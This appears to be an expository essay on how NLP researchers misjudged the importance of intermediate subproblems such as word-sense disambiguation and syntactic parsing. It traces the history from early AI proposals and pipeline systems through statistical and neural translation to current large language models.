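# How researchers misjudged which intermediate subproblems mattered for general AI

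## What an intermediate subproblem is, and how one can be misjudged

An intermediate subproblem is a task that researchers work on because they think a larger goal depends on it. For example, people who want a diagram of a sentence's grammar almost always want it to help translate the sentence or answer a question about it. In May 2016 Google released a parser, a program that produces such diagrams. In *Announcing SyntaxNet*, Petrov (2016) described parsers as "a key first component" of many systems for understanding language. In October 2018 Google released BERT, which had no parser and soon began to break records on many of the field's standard tests, according to an oral history in Quanta Magazine (2025). The leading systems since then have had no parser either.

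Parsing is one case among many. For decades researchers also worked on choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word and on writing down common-sense knowledge in formal languages, believing that general AI, or at least its main applications, required them. Later systems that learned the whole job from data bypassed much of this work. Predicting the next word of a text mattered far more than most of the field had expected. So researchers can err by working on a problem whose solution nobody ends up using, or by neglecting one that later systems rely on. Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, now have to make the same kind of judgment about which smaller problems they need to solve.

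### The first lists

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) started the field with *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which requested two months and ten people and listed seven "aspects of the artificial intelligence problem": automatic computers, programming a computer to use language, networks of artificial neurons, a theory of the size of a calculation, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. They did not order the items by which depended on which, but they judged that the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, not "lack of machine capacity".

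In 1961, Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* divided the work into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, and explained how each would help with the rest. A computer can in principle solve any problem whose answers it can check by trying every possibility, but there are usually far too many. Minsky put the number of move choices at about 10^40 for checkers and 10^120 for chess. Pattern recognition would reduce the search by matching each method to the situations that suit it. Learning would use earlier experience to guide the search, and planning would replace it with a much smaller search. Induction would let a machine build a model of its surroundings and so handle broad classes of problem. Some of these links were strict. For example, Minsky wrote that learning systems achieve nontrivial performance only when pattern recognition supplements them.

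The divisions soon became hard to maintain, even at Minsky's own institution. In the *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a request to the US defence research agency, the MIT group reported that it could no longer separate programs "cleanly into traditional parts and phases" such as pattern recognition, learning and planning. On harder and more practical problems, events on one level kept requiring attention on others.

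### Pipelines and end-to-end learning

Language research kept its divisions much longer. The usual design was a pipeline, in which each component passed its output to the next. Suppose a system has to answer the question "Which bank raised its fees?" A tagger first marks each word's part of speech, labeling "bank" a noun and "raised" a verb. A parser works out the grammatical structure, in which "bank" is the subject of "raised" and "fees" is the object. A disambiguation component picks the financial sense of "bank" over the riverside one. Another component translates the result into a formal expression, roughly "find every x such that x is a bank and x increased x's fees". A reasoner matches that expression against a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules in a formal language, and a generator puts the answer into English.

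Each stage in such a chain has its own definition of a right answer, its own labelled examples and its own score, so the work is easy to divide, and one group can spend years on parsing without touching translation. Errors also accumulate across stages. If six stages each get 95 percent of sentences right, and their mistakes are independent, only about 74 percent of sentences come through all six without an error. The reasoner has nothing to work on until the parser has run. This dependency can make parsing look essential, but it comes from the pipeline's design and doesn't show whether question answering itself needs a parser.

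End-to-end learning replaces the separate stages with one system that takes the raw input and produces the final output. Its developers correct it only on that final output. To build a translator this way, they collect many sentences with human translations and run a network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, on each source sentence. They compare the output with the human translation and shift all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody specifies what the middle of the network should compute, so something like a parse may or may not form there.

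A language model has an even plainer task, which is to predict text. Developers give it a passage with the next word missing, or with a word in the middle hidden, and the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that the writer actually used. For a model that predicts the next word, training lowers the sum of −log p(word | all the words before it) over the whole text. A true word to which the model gave a probability of 0.02 adds about 3.9 to that sum (in natural logarithms); at a probability of 0.5 it adds only 0.7. The text itself supplies the right answers, so no linguist has to label anything. BERT learned from 3.3 billion words of English, by filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence followed another, as Tenney, Das and Pavlick explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*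 (2019). (NLP is natural language processing, the field's name for itself.)

In 1961 Minsky described hill-climbing, which shifts parameters step by step towards a better score. He valued it because the work it requires grows only about as fast as the number of parameters, but he doubted that any one simple mechanism of this kind would yield "an efficient and general problem-solving machine". His doubt was reasonable at the time, and today's systems do contain more than hill-climbing, but they acquire most of their knowledge of language through it.

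Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine that one of the designers had stressed in a talk that the design drew on no insights about language. In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger model, and users could explain a new task to it in a few lines of ordinary English. Christopher Callison-Burch, of the University of Pennsylvania, tried it on the subjects of recent students' dissertations and found that the classical language tasks "just felt like they worked in one shot". This is only one researcher's first impression, but it suggests how suddenly the old division of labour came into question.

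### Necessity and progress

Choosing a subproblem involves a dependency claim about the end task, which is the task people ultimately want done. This claim usually has two parts that people fail to separate. The necessity claim is that no system can do the end task without solving the subproblem, and the progress claim is that solving the subproblem brings the end task nearer. Ide and Véronis (1998), in *Word Sense Disambiguation*, made both claims within a few lines about word-sense disambiguation (WSD), the task of deciding which listed meaning of a word a writer intends. They called WSD an "intermediate task", necessary "at one level or another" for most language processing. They considered it "obviously essential" for systems meant to understand language, and "at least helpful", and in some instances required, for other applications such as translation.

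Either part can be true while the other is false. Adding a parser might raise a small translation system's score by several points, while a differently built system without a parser scores higher still. The parser then brought progress, but good translation did not have to wait for good parsing. A subproblem can also be necessary even if work on it brings no progress. To translate "bank" into French, a system must choose between *banque* and *rive*, so in some sense it has to distinguish the two meanings. But a better stand-alone disambiguator may not change the translations, because the system already chooses correctly from the surrounding words and its errors lie elsewhere.

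Claims of necessity and claims of progress also require different evidence. A necessity claim covers every possible system, so a single working system without the solution refutes it, and no number of failures can establish it. Progress is a claim about particular systems at a particular time, so experiments on those systems can settle it. In practice, necessity claims are hard to refute. When NLP researchers surveyed their own community in the summer of 2022, nearly four years after BERT, they still included "Linguistic structure is necessary" in their list of thirty potentially controversial positions. Such a claim can stay open partly because "necessary" can mean either that a system needs a separate part for the job or that it needs the ability somewhere inside it.

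### Four outcomes

With that distinction in hand, one can sort subproblems by what became of them.

- *Needed as a separate part.* Successful systems contain a component built for the job and get worse without it. Look-ahead search in chess programs is a familiar candidate.
- *Needed, but arriving as a by-product.* The end task does call for the ability, and a system acquires it while training for something else, so a dedicated component adds little or nothing.
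- *A temporary aid.* The component improves results at one scale, meaning the amount of data, computation and model size in training, and stops helping at a larger one.
- *Not needed.* Systems do the end task well without the component and without the ability.

These overlap. A component may stop helping at a larger scale because the larger model learns the ability by itself.

When a translation system works well without a separate parser, its output doesn't show whether the model learned to parse as a by-product or never needed to. Researchers therefore use probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal states to see what information those states hold. Tenney and colleagues froze BERT's parameters, so that the model could not adapt to the test, and trained probes on eight labelling tasks from the traditional pipeline. BERT processes text in successive layers, 24 in its larger version.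 Information about parts of speech appeared earliest, followed by phrases and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Engineers used to chain the pipeline's components in roughly this order.

Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In one example, a baseball player "smoked toronto in the playoffs", and the probes on early layers labelled Toronto a city. They changed the label to a sports team only after identifying Toronto as the thing the player smoked. This fits rather well with the MIT group's 1970 complaint that events on one level require attention on others.

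Other models seem to share BERT's layering. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that syntax comes before meaning in large language models (LLMs), and partly confirms it. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with clear evidence that syntax comes early but only hints that meaning comes later.

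A probe can show that a model contains information, but not whether the model uses it, as Tenney and colleagues point out. A probe that finds nothing also does not prove that the information is absent. Probing alone therefore cannot show that a by-product was needed. In *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?*, Navigli (2026) argues that separate disambiguation modules "may no longer be necessary" because the ability emerges as a by-product of a model's broader competence. Navigli also finds that models still make errors on less common senses, so a by-product can be incomplete.

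### Problems called AI-complete

Some subproblems were labelled *AI-complete*, which seemed to settle their importance. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, applies the term to problems whose solution "presupposes" human-level AI, such as vision and natural language. Ide and Véronis noted that people had described word sense disambiguation (WSD) in this way, as solvable only after all the hard problems of AI. On this reading, general AI has to come before the subproblem can be solved. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (Yampolskiy, 2012) quotes a 1992 encyclopedia that makes the converse claim, that solving language would produce general AI. Its reasoning is that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so "a complete Natural Language system will also be a complete Intelligent system".

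Yampolskiy defined AI-completeness formally, using complexity theory as a model. A problem is AI-complete if humans can solve it and some fast (polynomial-time) procedure converts every other human-solvable problem into it. The Turing test, in which a machine must reply as a person would, is AI-complete because an examiner can pose any human-solvable problem as a question. Chess is not AI-complete because a chessboard holds too little information to encode arbitrary questions. But a solver for an AI-complete problem is guaranteed to solve the others only if it is right on every instance. Research on subproblems produces components without that guarantee, such as a disambiguator that is right 70 or even 95 percent of the time.

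An AI-complete problem is not a good stepping stone under either reading, because solving it either requires general AI first or amounts to achieving it. Researchers choosing a topic need to know whether a partial solution would help with anything, but the label describes only the difficulty of the full problem.

### Ablations and oracle tests

Two kinds of experiment test that more directly. An ablation removes a component and measures how much performance on the end task drops. An oracle test replaces the component's output with the correct answer to find how much a perfect solution would add. Suppose a translation system gets 620 of 1,000 sentences right with its disambiguation component and 600 without it. When human annotators supply the correct word senses, it gets 630. The component adds 20 correct sentences, and better disambiguation could add at most ten more to this system. The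 remaining 370 errors have other causes. If the oracle test had given 850, disambiguation would have been well worth working on.

These results apply only to the system tested. If engineers remove the parser from a pipeline and change nothing else, the score may drop to zero because the next stage needs a parse tree as input, so a fair ablation requires rebuilding or retraining the rest. Scale can also change the result. Suppose the same team trains on a hundred times as much text and gets 800 sentences right both with and without the disambiguation component. The component no longer helps, but the ablation doesn't show whether the larger system has learned to disambiguate or doesn't need to.

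An oracle test also depends on how researchers define the correct answer. A list of English word senses may group two meanings under one sense even though they have different French translations. Perfect labels from that list will then do little to improve translation into French, even if the system fails because it confuses those two meanings.

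## Word-sense disambiguation

Researchers concluded early on that machine translation would need a component for word-sense disambiguation, and they spent decades improving such components in isolation. Hardly anyone tested what one added to a complete translation system until 2005, and the result surprised the researchers who ran the test.

### Why translation seemed to depend on it

Weaver (1949), a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, raised the problem in a memorandum on translation by computer, though he worried in the cover note about the "probable naivete" of his ideas. As Hutchins (1999) recounts, Weaver asked readers to imagine going through a book with an opaque mask that shows one word at a time. The reader cannot tell whether "fast" means rapid or motionless. If the mask also shows N words on either side, the reader can decide once N is large enough. Weaver thus treated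 ambiguity as a question of how much context a machine needs.

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued that context alone would not be enough. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. An English "pen" can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and a French translator has to choose between *stylo* and *parc*. Grammar doesn't help, because both are nouns that can follow "in the". Readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box is much larger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. The story doesn't mention these sizes, and reading more of the surrounding text, as Weaver proposed, need not reveal them.

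Bar-Hillel considered the objection that engineers could supply the machine with such facts. He thought this would require a universal encyclopedia and dismissed the idea, partly because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. For example, anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. He concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach.

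Bar-Hillel's argument has held up better than his conclusion. Translators need to identify the right meaning of a word, and that sometimes takes knowledge of the world. But Bar-Hillel assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down for the machine. A model trained to predict billions of words picks up a good deal of it indirectly, since people seldom write about toy boxes being inside fountain pens.

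Masterman (1959), who led a language research group in Cambridge, answered an earlier version of the argument. Bar-Hillel had already constructed at least three such sentences and could clearly construct more, so she proposed looking for what they had in common instead of treating them one by one. She also defended a more modest goal, "Fully-Automatised Reasonably Idiomatic Machine Translation". How much disambiguation a translator needs depends on how good the translation has to be, and later claims that translation required disambiguation often left the quality unspecified.

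### The standard method

By the 1990s researchers were treating the problem as classification. They first needed a sense inventory, a fixed list of the meanings each word can have. For English this was usually WordNet, a lexical database that gives each sense a short definition. It lists 17 senses for the noun "field", including enclosed farmland, a battlefield and an open plain.

Researchers then needed text labelled with word senses. SemCor, released in 1993, contained about 226,000 words that annotators had marked with their WordNet senses. A program extracted features of each labelled word's context: the words immediately to the left and right, other nearby words, and often grammatical relations from a parser. A classifier then learned which features go with which sense.

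One of the simplest classifiers, naive Bayes, gives each sense *s* the score P(*s*) × P(*f*₁ | *s*) × P(*f*₂ | *s*) × …, where the *f*'s are the features, and picks the sense with the highest score. For the sentence "He drank a shot of whisky," suppose that in the labelled text "shot" means an attempt 40 percent of the time and a small drink 5 percent of the time, and that "whisky" appears nearby in 20 percent of the drink examples and 0.1 percent of the attempt examples. With this one feature, the drink scores 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 and the attempt 0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004, so the classifier correctly picks the drink, although it is the rarer sense. If the annotators had never come across a shot of whisky, however, the classifier could not have learned to connect "whisky" with the drink. Most senses of most words are rare, so the labelled text very often lacked the examples a classifier needed.

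From 1998, the Senseval contests scored competing systems on shared test texts. According to Navigli, the classifiers of that period stalled at 70 to 73 percent. A program that ignores context and always picks a word's most frequent sense scores about 65 percent on a later collection that combined these tests, so the work on context had produced a fairly small improvement. Neural systems reached about 80 percent around 2020, and then progress slowed again.

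Part of the trouble was that even experts could disagree about the correct labels. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had three professional lexicographers independently label 363 test items on which AI models' answers had differed from the official one. All three chose the same WordNet sense on only 35.5 percent of these unusually contentious items. In one, a newspaper quotes a scientist with the words "says Ray White". WordNet separates saying aloud from stating an opinion, and the lexicographers split partly because they couldn't tell whether White had spoken or written the words. A French translator wouldn't need to know, because *dit* works for both senses. When the researchers merged such near-duplicate senses, three-way agreement rose to 63.1 percent.

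The training labels had similar problems. Philippov and colleagues used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to relabel all of SemCor, and its labels differed from the original annotators' on 21 percent of the words. They then retrained three disambiguation systems from 2020 and 2021 on the new labels, changing nothing else. Scores on the standard test, which humans had labelled years before, rose by 2.4 to 3.4 points. The gains came on words used in less common senses. So for years researchers had competed over methods while flawed labels held all the methods back, and some of the distinctions they were trying to get right made no difference to translation.

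### The experiment of 2005

In *Word Sense Disambiguation vs. Statistical Machine Translation*, Carpuat and Wu (2005) tested the belief, which they called common but unproved, that disambiguation helps translation. They wrote that asking disambiguation specialists whether it helps could bring responses that "border on implying that even asking the question is heretical". A 1991 pilot study had found a benefit in French-to-English translation, but only for words with exactly two senses.

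They used a statistical translation system of a type common at the time. Given a Chinese sentence *c*, it searched for the English sentence *e* that maximized P(*c* | *e*) × P(*e*). The first factor came from a translation model, which had learned word correspondences from about a million pairs of United Nations sentences. The second came from a language model, which predicted each English word from the two words before it and so gave high scores to fluent phrases. The system had very little other information about context.

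The disambiguation system was about as good as any then available. It had won the Chinese part of Senseval-3 by a large margin, using a majority vote of four classifiers. It covered 20 Chinese words with about four senses each, and had learned from only about 37 labelled examples per word. Its senses came from HowNet, a knowledge base that attaches English glosses to Chinese meanings. For *lu*, one group of senses had the glosses "path, road, route, way" and another had "distance". Carpuat and Wu used these glosses to turn each predicted sense into a set of permitted English translations.

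They tested the system on the 175 sentences in a 2004 translation evaluation that contained any of the 20 words. They measured quality with BLEU, which automatically scores a translation between 0 and 1 based on how many short word sequences it shares with human translations of the same sentence. The translation system scored 0.1310 by itself. The score fell to 0.1239 when the disambiguator restricted the decoder (the program that searches for the best English sentence) to the permitted translations.

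The glosses may have been too narrow because they held only dictionary forms, so the researchers added inflected forms and synonyms that the translation system had learned, and got 0.1232. Letting the system translate freely and then swapping in the disambiguator's word gave 0.1253. Of the 15 words for which they published separate scores, eight did worse with the steered decoder, three were unchanged and four improved, two of them only slightly. These results are decent evidence that using disambiguation this way brought no large benefit, but with only 175 sentences, the differences are too small to show convincingly that it did harm.

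Carpuat and Wu called one reason the "language model effect". The Chinese word *chongji* can mean a shock or an impact. In some sentences the disambiguator correctly chose "impact", as human translators had, while the translation system chose "shock". But forcing the decoder to use "impact" lowered the score. The language model's training data contained too few phrases with "impact" for the system to build a good sentence around it, and the output was "against Japan for peace constitution impact". With enough such phrases, the system would probably have chosen "impact" without the disambiguator.

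This doesn't explain everything, because swapping the word in afterwards avoids the effect and still didn't help. In one sentence the system wrote that a new president "will still face old problems", and the swap turned "old" into "outdated", which is a defensible reading of the Chinese but a worse translation. BLEU's preference for fluent sequences doesn't fully explain the lack of improvement either, since a version of the score that counts only single words gave much the same result.

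Carpuat and Wu wanted to follow up with an oracle test, using the correct senses to see whether perfect disambiguation would help translation, but nobody had the data to do so. The two communities had built their test sets separately, so the translation test sentences had no sense labels and the labelled Senseval sentences had no English translations. The experiment therefore could not separate the disambiguator's mistakes from the translation system's inability to use correct senses.

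In a companion experiment, *Evaluating the Word Sense Disambiguation Performance of Statistical Machine Translation*, Carpuat and Wu tested the translation system on the Senseval task by mapping its English word choices back to Chinese senses. It got 25.6 percent right, and 33.0 percent after they adapted it to the test. The dedicated disambiguator got 66.2 percent, twice the adapted system's score, yet it had not improved translation. Part of the gap may come from the test material, because the translation system had learned from United Nations documents and was probably better at choosing words in that kind of text. But Carpuat and Wu found the two results puzzling together, and they suspected that translation systems needed a different design.

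### Disambiguation without a dictionary

Two papers in 2007 found ways to make disambiguation help translation. In *Improving Statistical Machine Translation Using Word Sense Disambiguation*, Carpuat and Wu replaced the HowNet senses of a Chinese phrase with the English phrases that the translation system had seen it correspond to. Ordinary translated text could then supply the training examples without annotators, and the method could cover every phrase the system knew instead of 20 words. The classifier now gave the decoder a probability for each candidate instead of imposing a translation, and the decoder weighed that probability along with the language model and its other features. BLEU rose from 20.41 to 20.92 (on the 0-to-100 scale that had become usual) on a large Chinese-to-English news test, and it also rose on three smaller tests of travel conversation.

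Chan, Ng and Chiang, in *Word Sense Disambiguation Improves Statistical Machine Translation*, similarly added a classifier for Chinese words and two-word phrases to Hiero, one of the best translation systems of the time. BLEU rose from 29.73 to 30.30, a statistically significant gain.

The titles of both 2007 papers present the results as a success for word-sense disambiguation, which is partly fair, because using a wider context to choose words did improve translation. But the new classifiers no longer used the hand-made list of senses and the expert-labelled text that had defined the research programme. They predicted which English phrase to use, which was what the translation system needed, and the benefit was about half a BLEU point. Since the definition of a sense, the training data, the coverage and the method of integration all changed together, it's hard to say how much each contributed.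 In 2005 Carpuat and Wu had doubted that adding the old disambiguator's predictions as one more feature would make much difference, and the 2007 results don't show whether they were right.

### Neural translation absorbs the task

Neural translation systems, which took over from about 2016, made this kind of classifier redundant. They compute a representation of each source word from the whole sentence, then choose each output word using those representations and the output so far. There is no separate step for determining a word's sense.

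Researchers can easily test whether a translation system settles senses correctly. In 2017 a group at Zurich and Edinburgh built a contrastive test in which a system had to assign a higher probability to a correct translation than to a copy with the wrong sense. Rios, Müller and Sennrich adapted it in *The Word Sense Disambiguation Test Suite at WMT18* (2018) to check the translations that systems produce. They collected 3,249 German sentences containing one of 20 ambiguous nouns, such as *Schlange* (snake or queue) and *Gericht* (court or dish). A program searched each translation for the right and wrong English words, and a person checked the unclear cases, which were about five percent of the total.

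A leading neural system from 2016 got 81.1 percent right, its 2017 successor got 86.3 percent, and the best system of 2018 got 93.6 percent. The early neural systems wrote better English than the older statistical systems but were no better at choosing meanings. A syntax-based statistical system from 2016 got 81.3 percent, slightly more than the neural system from that year, even though the neural system's BLEU score on news was five points higher. Rios and colleagues credit the later progress partly to more training data and partly to deeper networks and the transformer design. One 2018 system with roughly the same data as the 2017 system still beat it by two points.

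The test covers only 20 nouns, each with clearly distinct meanings, so it avoids the overly fine sense distinctions that had been a problem with WordNet. Some of the systems tested were trained without any example translations. These tended to give an ambiguous word the same translation everywhere, got fewer than half the cases right, and had by far the lowest BLEU scores on the test sentences.

Researchers also found that models trained only to predict text represent word senses. BERT, for example, represents each occurrence of a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding words. Navigli reviews studies in which the embeddings of an ambiguous word form separate clusters that match its senses. One of them found that, on average, less than 5 percent of the variation in a word's embeddings came from the word itself rather than its context. Another, from 2019,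 built a disambiguator by averaging BERT's embeddings for each labelled sense and assigning each new occurrence to the nearest average. It beat the specialised systems of the day, although nobody had trained BERT to tell senses apart. The clusters are less distinct for very fine distinctions between senses, and the embeddings over-represent frequent senses.

### How well current models do it

Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, gave language models a sentence, a target word and the word's WordNet definitions, and asked them to choose the definition that fit. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored about the same as ConSeC, the best specialised system in the comparison. On a random sample of 400 items, GPT-4o scored 82.5 percent and a human expert in lexical semantics scored 91.25 percent.

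The researchers then reviewed the mistakes and judged 25 of GPT-4o's 70 to be serious, such as reading "started to cross the street" as a sudden movement of surprise. The other 45 were borderline cases that came from WordNet's fine distinctions. Only 2 of the expert's 35 errors were serious, and this gap in serious errors is a better measure of the difference between the two than their overall scores. But much of GPT-4o's trouble came from how the dictionary divides up meanings. When it could explain a word freely instead of choosing from a list, a human judge rated 96 percent of its explanations on the same collection as good.

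The language model GPT-4o beat specialised systems on two harder test collections. It scored 45.6 percent on one made up of items that every specialised system had failed, and 76.8 percent on another with text from 42 subject areas. ConSeC, a specialised system, did better on the easier items. Training for the subproblem had produced a system that handled typical cases well but unusual ones poorly.

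Newer models have closed most of the gap with the expert. In tests by Philippov and colleagues in mid-2026, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored about 92 percent on the labels that Meconi and colleagues had used, close to the expert's score on a sample from the same collection. They scored about 95 percent on labels corrected by the three lexicographers. GPT-5.5 had helped select the labels for review, which might have favoured it, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released after that selection, gained almost as much from the corrections. The three models scored 65 to 68 percent on the 307 contested items that kept a label, and about 87 percent once near-duplicate senses were merged. With merged senses, the models agreed with the lexicographers about as often as the lexicographers agreed with one another.

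Translation is a harder test because the system isn't given a list of meanings to choose from. DiBiMT, a hand-made test set, checks how systems translate ambiguous English words, including those in uncommon senses, into several other languages. Navigli reports that GPT-4 gave a suitable translation about 70 percent of the time on average and about 60 percent in some languages, and that even systems with high BLEU scores tended to choose the common meaning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most entries to the main annual translation contest used large language models by 2025. Models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, probably do better on rare senses, but a score of 95 percent with the options supplied doesn't show that they have stopped making these mistakes.

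A problem similar to the language model effect persists. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) discusses systems that give a language model dictionary entries along with the text to translate. In an evaluation of legal translation from Italian into South Tyrolean German, the best model used the supplied term only 64.5 percent of the time. Other work found that models tended to use a common translation instead of the one in their instructions. As in 2005, correct lexical information helps little if the rest of the system overrides it. However, modern models can use an unfamiliar word fluently once they adopt it, and bilingual hints have improved translation for specialised subjects and for languages with little training text.

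### A by-product, and what remains of the task

Of the four possible outcomes, "needed, but arriving as a by-product" fits word-sense disambiguation best. A good translator has to know whether a word means a snake or a queue, and systems acquired this ability by learning to translate or to predict text, improving as they grew. The separate classifiers of 2007 were a temporary aid. Carpuat and Wu observed in 2005 that disambiguation is ultimately "a method of compensating for sparse data", which would explain why the need for a special component faded as data grew, and why lexical hints still help in languages with little data. Translators mostly never needed WordNet's finest distinctions.

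Navigli wants to keep disambiguation tests as a diagnostic, even if systems no longer need disambiguation modules, because systems still perform worst on rare senses. An overall score such as BLEU averages over thousands of words, most of them used in common senses, so a system can mistranslate nearly every rare sense with little effect on its score. A test made of ambiguous words reveals these errors and shows what kind they are. In one experiment he cites, researchers replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one, so that a model had to choose the sense from context alone. GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 70 to about 56 percent, which suggests that it had been relying on what it had learned about the word. He recommends reporting results separately for rare senses and specialised subjects, covering more languages than English, and checking which sense a model uses when it writes freely.

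This claim is much weaker than the old one and more plausible. It requires only that sense errors matter to users and that ordinary scores don't reveal them, and the DiBiMT results support both points. Navigli has helped to build several of these tests, including DiBiMT, so he has some stake in their continued use. The case is strongest for tests that examine translations. Tests that involve choosing among WordNet definitions in English are becoming less informative, because the leading models now differ by less than a point and many of the remaining errors concern distinctions that experts don't draw consistently either.

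A few applications need the sense labels themselves. Most of Philippov's co-authors work for Glite, which is building a dictionary for language learners and wants to label the sense of every word in large collections of film subtitles. Running GPT-5.5 at its highest setting costs about $10,700 per million words, so the company instead trained a small disambiguation system on the SemCor labels that GPT-5.5 had rewritten. The small system costs about 13 cents per million words and gets about 90 percent right on the corrected test, compared with 95.6 percent for GPT-5.5.

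## Syntactic parsing

The sentences "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a system that knows only what each word means can't tell them apart. It also has to work out how the words fit together. For decades most researchers assumed that this required a parser. *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?* (Glavaš and Vulić, 2021) describes a "rather strong common belief" that understanding language "crucially depends on explicit syntax". By the time Glavaš and Vulić tested that belief, translation systems had worked well without a parser for several years.

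### What a parser does

A parser takes a sentence and returns a tree that shows which words belong with which. In a dependency tree, the kind that Google's SyntaxNet produces, every word except the root attaches to another word, called its head. Petrov gave the example "Alice drove down the street in her car". The root is "drove", "Alice" and "down" attach to it, and "street" attaches to "down". The word "in" could attach to "drove", meaning that Alice is driving in her car, or to "street", meaning that the street is inside the car. Both trees are grammatical, though people hardly notice the second. A sentence of 20 or 30 words can have tens of thousands of possible trees, nearly all of them absurd.

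Whether a system needs to choose between the trees depends on its task. To answer "Where was Alice?", it has to attach the phrase correctly. But it can translate the sentence into French without choosing, because *Alice a descendu la rue dans sa voiture* keeps the phrases in the same order and has the same two readings.

SyntaxNet processes a sentence from left to right and builds the parse tree step by step. Each step either takes in the next word or links two words already taken in, so a sentence of *m* words requires 2*m* decisions. A neural network scores the options. Because an early choice may turn out to be wrong, the parser keeps several partial trees and drops those that score too far below the others.

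Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016) found in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* that their parser worked better when it compared whole series of decisions. Many earlier parsers turned the scores at each step into probabilities that add up to one. If an early mistake leaves only one way to continue, that continuation gets a probability of one, however badly it fits the rest of the sentence, so later words cannot count against the mistake. Andor and colleagues instead gave a series of decisions *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ the probability exp(score(*d*₁) + … + score(*d*ₙ)) / Z, where Z is the sum of the same exponential over every possible series. A bad fit late in the sentence then lowers the probability of the whole series. This change raised accuracy from 81.35 to 93.60 percent when the parsers could not look ahead at later words, and by about one point when they could.

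### The Penn Treebank

Parsers learned to make these decisions from treebanks, collections of sentences that people have annotated with trees. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus 1993) describes the standard one for English, the Penn Treebank. Between 1989 and 1992, the University of Pennsylvania project labelled the parts of speech in more than 4.5 million words and added tree structure to over half of them. The text was mostly news, but it also included chapters by Mark Twain and Herman Melville, and government bulletins on when to plant flowers.

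A program called Fidditch drafted each tree, and annotators corrected the draft with a mouse, averaging about 750 words an hour. Marcus calculated that five part-time annotators could finish about 2.5 million words a year at that rate.

Fidditch deliberately left most prepositional phrases unattached. Marcus explained that finding the right place for them "almost always requires extrasyntactic information", which the annotators had to supply. Sometimes even they had no basis for a choice. In the phrase "a boatload of samurai warriors blown ashore 375 years ago", the last five words can describe either the boatload or the warriors. The meaning is the same either way, so the annotators used a special mark to record both attachments.

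To score a parser, researchers train it on one part of a treebank and test it on another. The unlabelled attachment score is the percentage of words that the parser attaches to the correct head. For the labelled score, the parser must also name the right relation, such as subject or object. Both scores count every word equally, so they can make a serious error look small. The sentence about Alice has eight words, and seven of them are attached correctly in the tree that puts the street inside the car, for a score of 87.5 percent.

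A parser with a high score can also still produce many faulty trees. If errors were independent, a parser that attached 94 percent of words correctly would produce a perfect tree for only about 29 percent of 20-word sentences. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share of perfect trees is probably higher.

Research groups competed for small gains on this scale. Andor and colleagues compared parsers on the treebank's Wall Street Journal text and reported unlabelled scores of 92.89 percent for a 2013 parser and 94.61 percent for their own. A gain of that size could be hard to achieve, but the score didn't show whether it would improve translation or question answering.

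### Two Google systems of 2016

When Google released SyntaxNet in May 2016, Petrov wrote that it "provides a foundation" for systems that understand language and might help with applications such as translation. The release included an English parser, Parsey McParseface, which attached just over 94 percent of words correctly in news text. Petrov knew of no formal study of human performance, but in Google's annotation projects, trained linguists agreed with one another in 96 to 97 percent of cases. He concluded that the parser was approaching human performance, though only on well-formed text. On web text, he put its accuracy at just over 90 percent. Andor and colleagues report 89.08 percent for the released parser and 90.17 percent for a version that kept more partial trees at each step.

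Most of the remaining errors involved attachments like the one in the Alice sentence. Petrov wrote that resolving these required real-world knowledge, for example that a street is unlikely to be in a car. Marcus had said much the same 23 years earlier, and Bar-Hillel's example of the toy box in the pen had shown a similar problem for word senses. A parser needed some information about a sentence's meaning to resolve these attachments, even though parsing was supposed to come first so that later components could work out the meaning.

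Four months later Google published a translation system that had no parser. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes its three parts: an encoder that turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), a decoder that produces the translation piece by piece, and an attention network that lets the decoder draw on different parts of the source sentence at each step. The system split words using only statistics, without regard to grammar, so it divided "feud" into "fe" and "ud".

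Bilingual raters scored translations of 500 sentences for each language pair on a scale from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, Google's older statistical system averaged 3.694, the neural system 4.263 and human translators 4.636. The neural system closed 60 percent of the gap between the old system and the humans, which Wu and colleagues report as a 60 percent reduction in errors. Across the six directions they tested, the figure ranged from 58 to 87 percent. The test sentences were isolated and fairly simple, so the scores probably overstate how well both systems translate.

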